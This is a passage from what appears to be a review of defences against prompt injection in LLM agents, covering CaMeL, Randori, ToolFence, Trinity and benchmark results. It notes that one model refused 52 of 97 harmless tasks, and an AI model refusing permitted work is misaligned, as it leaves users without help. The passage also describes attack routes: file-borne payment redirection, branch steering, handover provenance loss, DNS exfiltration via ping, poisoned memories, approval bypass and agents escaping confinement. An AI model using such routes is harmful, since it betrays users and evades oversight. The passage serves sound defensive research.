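If the email contains a request for a rival's contract, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write a bad summary. The program has no step that opens the shared drive, and nothing in the email can add one. This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, does not cover the content of the summary, which could still include a false bank account number. The interpreter could use the number's label to block it from a payment, but only if someone had written that rule.

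### What the plan stops and what the policy stops

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policy checks. The benchmark pairs each of 16 tasks with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97, the attack needs a tool that the user's task would never call for, such as a payment tool when the user wants a summary of recent transactions. Writing the plan before the agent reads anything generally stops these attacks. In the other 47, the plan could already include every tool the attacker needs, so the attacker may only have to change a value, such as the account that receives a payment.

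With the policy checks off, a few attacks succeeded, including 3 in 141 runs of the harder combinations on one model. Two attacks also succeeded among the easier combinations, both when the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so the file's author could control the agent again.

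With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the checks off. A task such as "pay the bill in this file" requires taking the account from outside text, which a strict policy forbids.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, to reduce this drawback. It keeps its checks on, but its plan may "endorse" a piece of outside data, and the agent then treats that data as trusted. Randori completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and attackers succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both of those runs, the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Switching endorsement off stopped this attack, but it also stopped the agent from doing legitimate tasks of the same kind. The attack and the task needed the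 same permission, so no rule about sources could block one and allow the other.

The study also found leaks in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program changes a public value only when a secret bank balance is low. If the value stays the same, the balance must be high, but CaMeL still labels the value public. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that their own system prevents this kind of error. Their success rates come from testing their own agent, and some of their CaMeL runs did not finish.

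CaMeL is harder to use when an agent operates a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans that anticipate what might appear on the screen. These plans had about 41 tool calls each, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. Their version kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

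It also allowed "branch steering", in which an attacker leads the agent down a path already in the plan. For example, if the plan has a step for closing cookie notices, the agent may click a fake notice inside an advertisement. A policy does little to prevent this because the same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

### Agents that are secure separately

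Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL's protection survives when agents call one another. They applied CaMeL to three agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and an attacker had put a request in the database to send the same information to an outside email address.

The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans because their privileged models never received the attacker's text. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, and the handover did not preserve the text's source. The notification agent trusted the orchestrator, so its privileged model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and planned an extra email to the attacker. The attack succeeded although each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

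The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. For example, the orchestrator tells the notification agent to send "the provided content" and passes the summary in a variable that the agent's privileged model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows the attack success rate for five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and design.

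| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that beat CaMeL on the separate agents went through the handover, and none succeeded once multi-CaMeL protected it. This is good evidence that those attacks needed provenance loss. But there were only about nine such attacks in 4,745 attempts, judging by the percentages. They were AgentDojo's fixed attacks, not designed to exploit the handover, so an attacker who knew about the gap would probably succeed more often. The tests used no security policies, so they did not measure CaMeL's protection against attacks that only change a value.

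Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark. An agent that refuses this often will resist many attacks, but the refusals don't make it more useful.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how the defences affect ordinary work using AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. For example, an assistant that opens an email and finds only "see attached" cannot open the attachment unless the plan allowed for that step.

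### Permissions for a single task

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop but narrows the agent's permissions to the current task. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside content. It lists the tools the agent may use, where each important value must come from, and how many times each action may happen. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the list.

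In their example, the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. The software allows that payment but blocks a $100 payment to an account named in another message. It also blocks a second payment to the right account. If the task turns out to need a tool that is not on the list, another isolated model decides whether to add it.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% and lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 2.0 percentage points. In a subset of runs, its running-time overhead was 1.63×, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL. Li and colleagues also tested it on poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memories and attacks spread over many steps. ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

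These are strong results, but Li and colleagues tested their own system, and at least the multi-step attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the design would probably target the model that can add permissions, since it has to evaluate requests that hostile text may have prompted.

### The case for enforcement outside the model

CaMeL and ToolFence both enforce their rules in ordinary software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives three advantages of this approach. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, and they can check the rules and the software against a specification. If the software works correctly, they can also tighten a policy without accidentally allowing something it used to forbid, whereas retraining a model might allow it.

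Bhattarai and Vu propose a design called Trinity with three parts:

- a fixed list of actions, with a non-AI gate that allows or denies each one
- labels on data, including anything the agent saves to memory
- a split between a planner, which reads outside content, and a worker, which has the privileges to act.

In one example rule, if the latest input is untrusted, the gate refuses any action that reads confidential material until the user confirms it. In the office assistant's case, this would stop a stranger's email from getting the assistant to read a contract without the user's confirmation.

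Trinity has targets but no test results. Bhattarai and Vu want the gate to wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and to reduce task success by less than 10%. Those targets are demanding, given that CaMeL lost about half its banking tasks when Garby and colleagues enabled its policies. ToolFence's loss of 2.0 points suggests the targets may be achievable for some tasks.

### Why policies are hard to write

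The main objection to these designs is that someone has to write the policy, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that this is difficult. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" also depends on context, and software cannot enforce it until someone defines "sensitive".

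A single mistake can defeat a reasonable policy. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown addresses, but it allowed the network command `ping` without asking. Before `ping` contacts a server, the computer looks up the server's address, and an attacker could hide a stolen key in that lookup.

Labels have the same problem as the integrity rule, because nearly everything the office assistant writes would soon carry some outsider's label. Exceptions such as Randori's endorsements restore some usefulness, but each one can let an attack through.

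Some legitimate tasks also depend on outside instructions. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails the user a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it. An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not complete the login. Bhattarai and Vu reply that every useful deployment limits its agent somehow, and that explicit limits are better than ones the model has to infer. This is a good argument for writing the limits down, but choosing the right limits is still just as difficult.

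Having a model write the policy, as ToolFence does, saves work, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that nobody can guarantee such a policy matches what the user meant. Writing the policy this way is still safer than asking a model to judge each action after it has read hostile text. ToolFence's model sees only the request and the tool descriptions when it writes the initial policy, so it may misunderstand the request, but a stranger's email cannot influence what it writes.

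OpenAI's test agents broke out of their confinement, which raises another objection, that a capable agent will escape any confinement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the controls failed because they did not cover the package server's own outside requests. That explanation does not show that confinement is hopeless, but it does mean that designers have to treat every service an agent can reach as part of the barrier.

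### The seven patterns and five controls

The table compares the seven patterns with five controls. "Tested" means researchers measured attacks against a system that included the control. "Argued" means the control has a plausible mechanism, but none of the tests above measured it. A dash means the control has little direct effect. Some placements are judgement calls.

| Pattern | Narrow credentials or permissions | Source labels | Outward-traffic limits | Memory controls | Verified agent identity |
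|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Tested | Tested | Argued | – | – |
| Confused deputy | Tested | Tested | Argued | – | – |
| Provenance loss | – | Tested | – | Argued | Argued |
| State poisoning | Tested | Argued | Argued | Argued | – |
| Transitive trust | Tested | Tested | – | – | Argued |
| Unsafe composition | Tested | Argued | Argued | – | – |
| Approval mismatch | Argued | – | – | – | – |

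The tested entries in the first column come from ToolFence, which limits what an agent may do with its credentials but does not issue weaker ones. ToolFence also checks where values come from, so its results do not show how much narrow permissions would achieve on their own. The tested entries for source labels come from CaMeL and its successors, which combine labels with a plan written in advance. The handover experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels, because every agent in it already had such a plan.

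**Outward-traffic limits.** As with the trifecta, the case for limiting outward traffic is strong against data theft but not against other harm. In an attack called SpAIware, a planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's later conversations to an attacker by loading an invisible image. Blocking unknown servers would have stopped the theft even if the planted memory remained. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a company allows email, an injected instruction can make the agent send the data in a plausible message.

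**Memory controls.** Bhattarai and Vu propose labelling each saved item and, by default, blocking agents from writing to shared memory. The block would keep one employee's poisoned note from reaching her colleagues, but the note could still mislead her own assistant. The MemoryDojo experiments compared whole memory systems, so they do not show what effect a rule about sources would have.

**Verified agent identity.** A verified identity would stop an outsider from posing as the colleague's assistant, but it would not help if the real assistant passed on a request from a web page, as in the salary file example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about signed documents and code: a signature shows who sent something, but not whether it is safe. In the handover experiment, the notification agent correctly identified the orchestrator as the source of its request and still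 sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

**Approval mismatch.** Microsoft's red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, but only one control has an entry for this pattern, and that entry is based on argument rather than a test. A permission tied to one recipient and one payment would prevent the agent from using an approval for anything else. It would not protect an employee who approved the wrong recipient because the request described the payment misleadingly.
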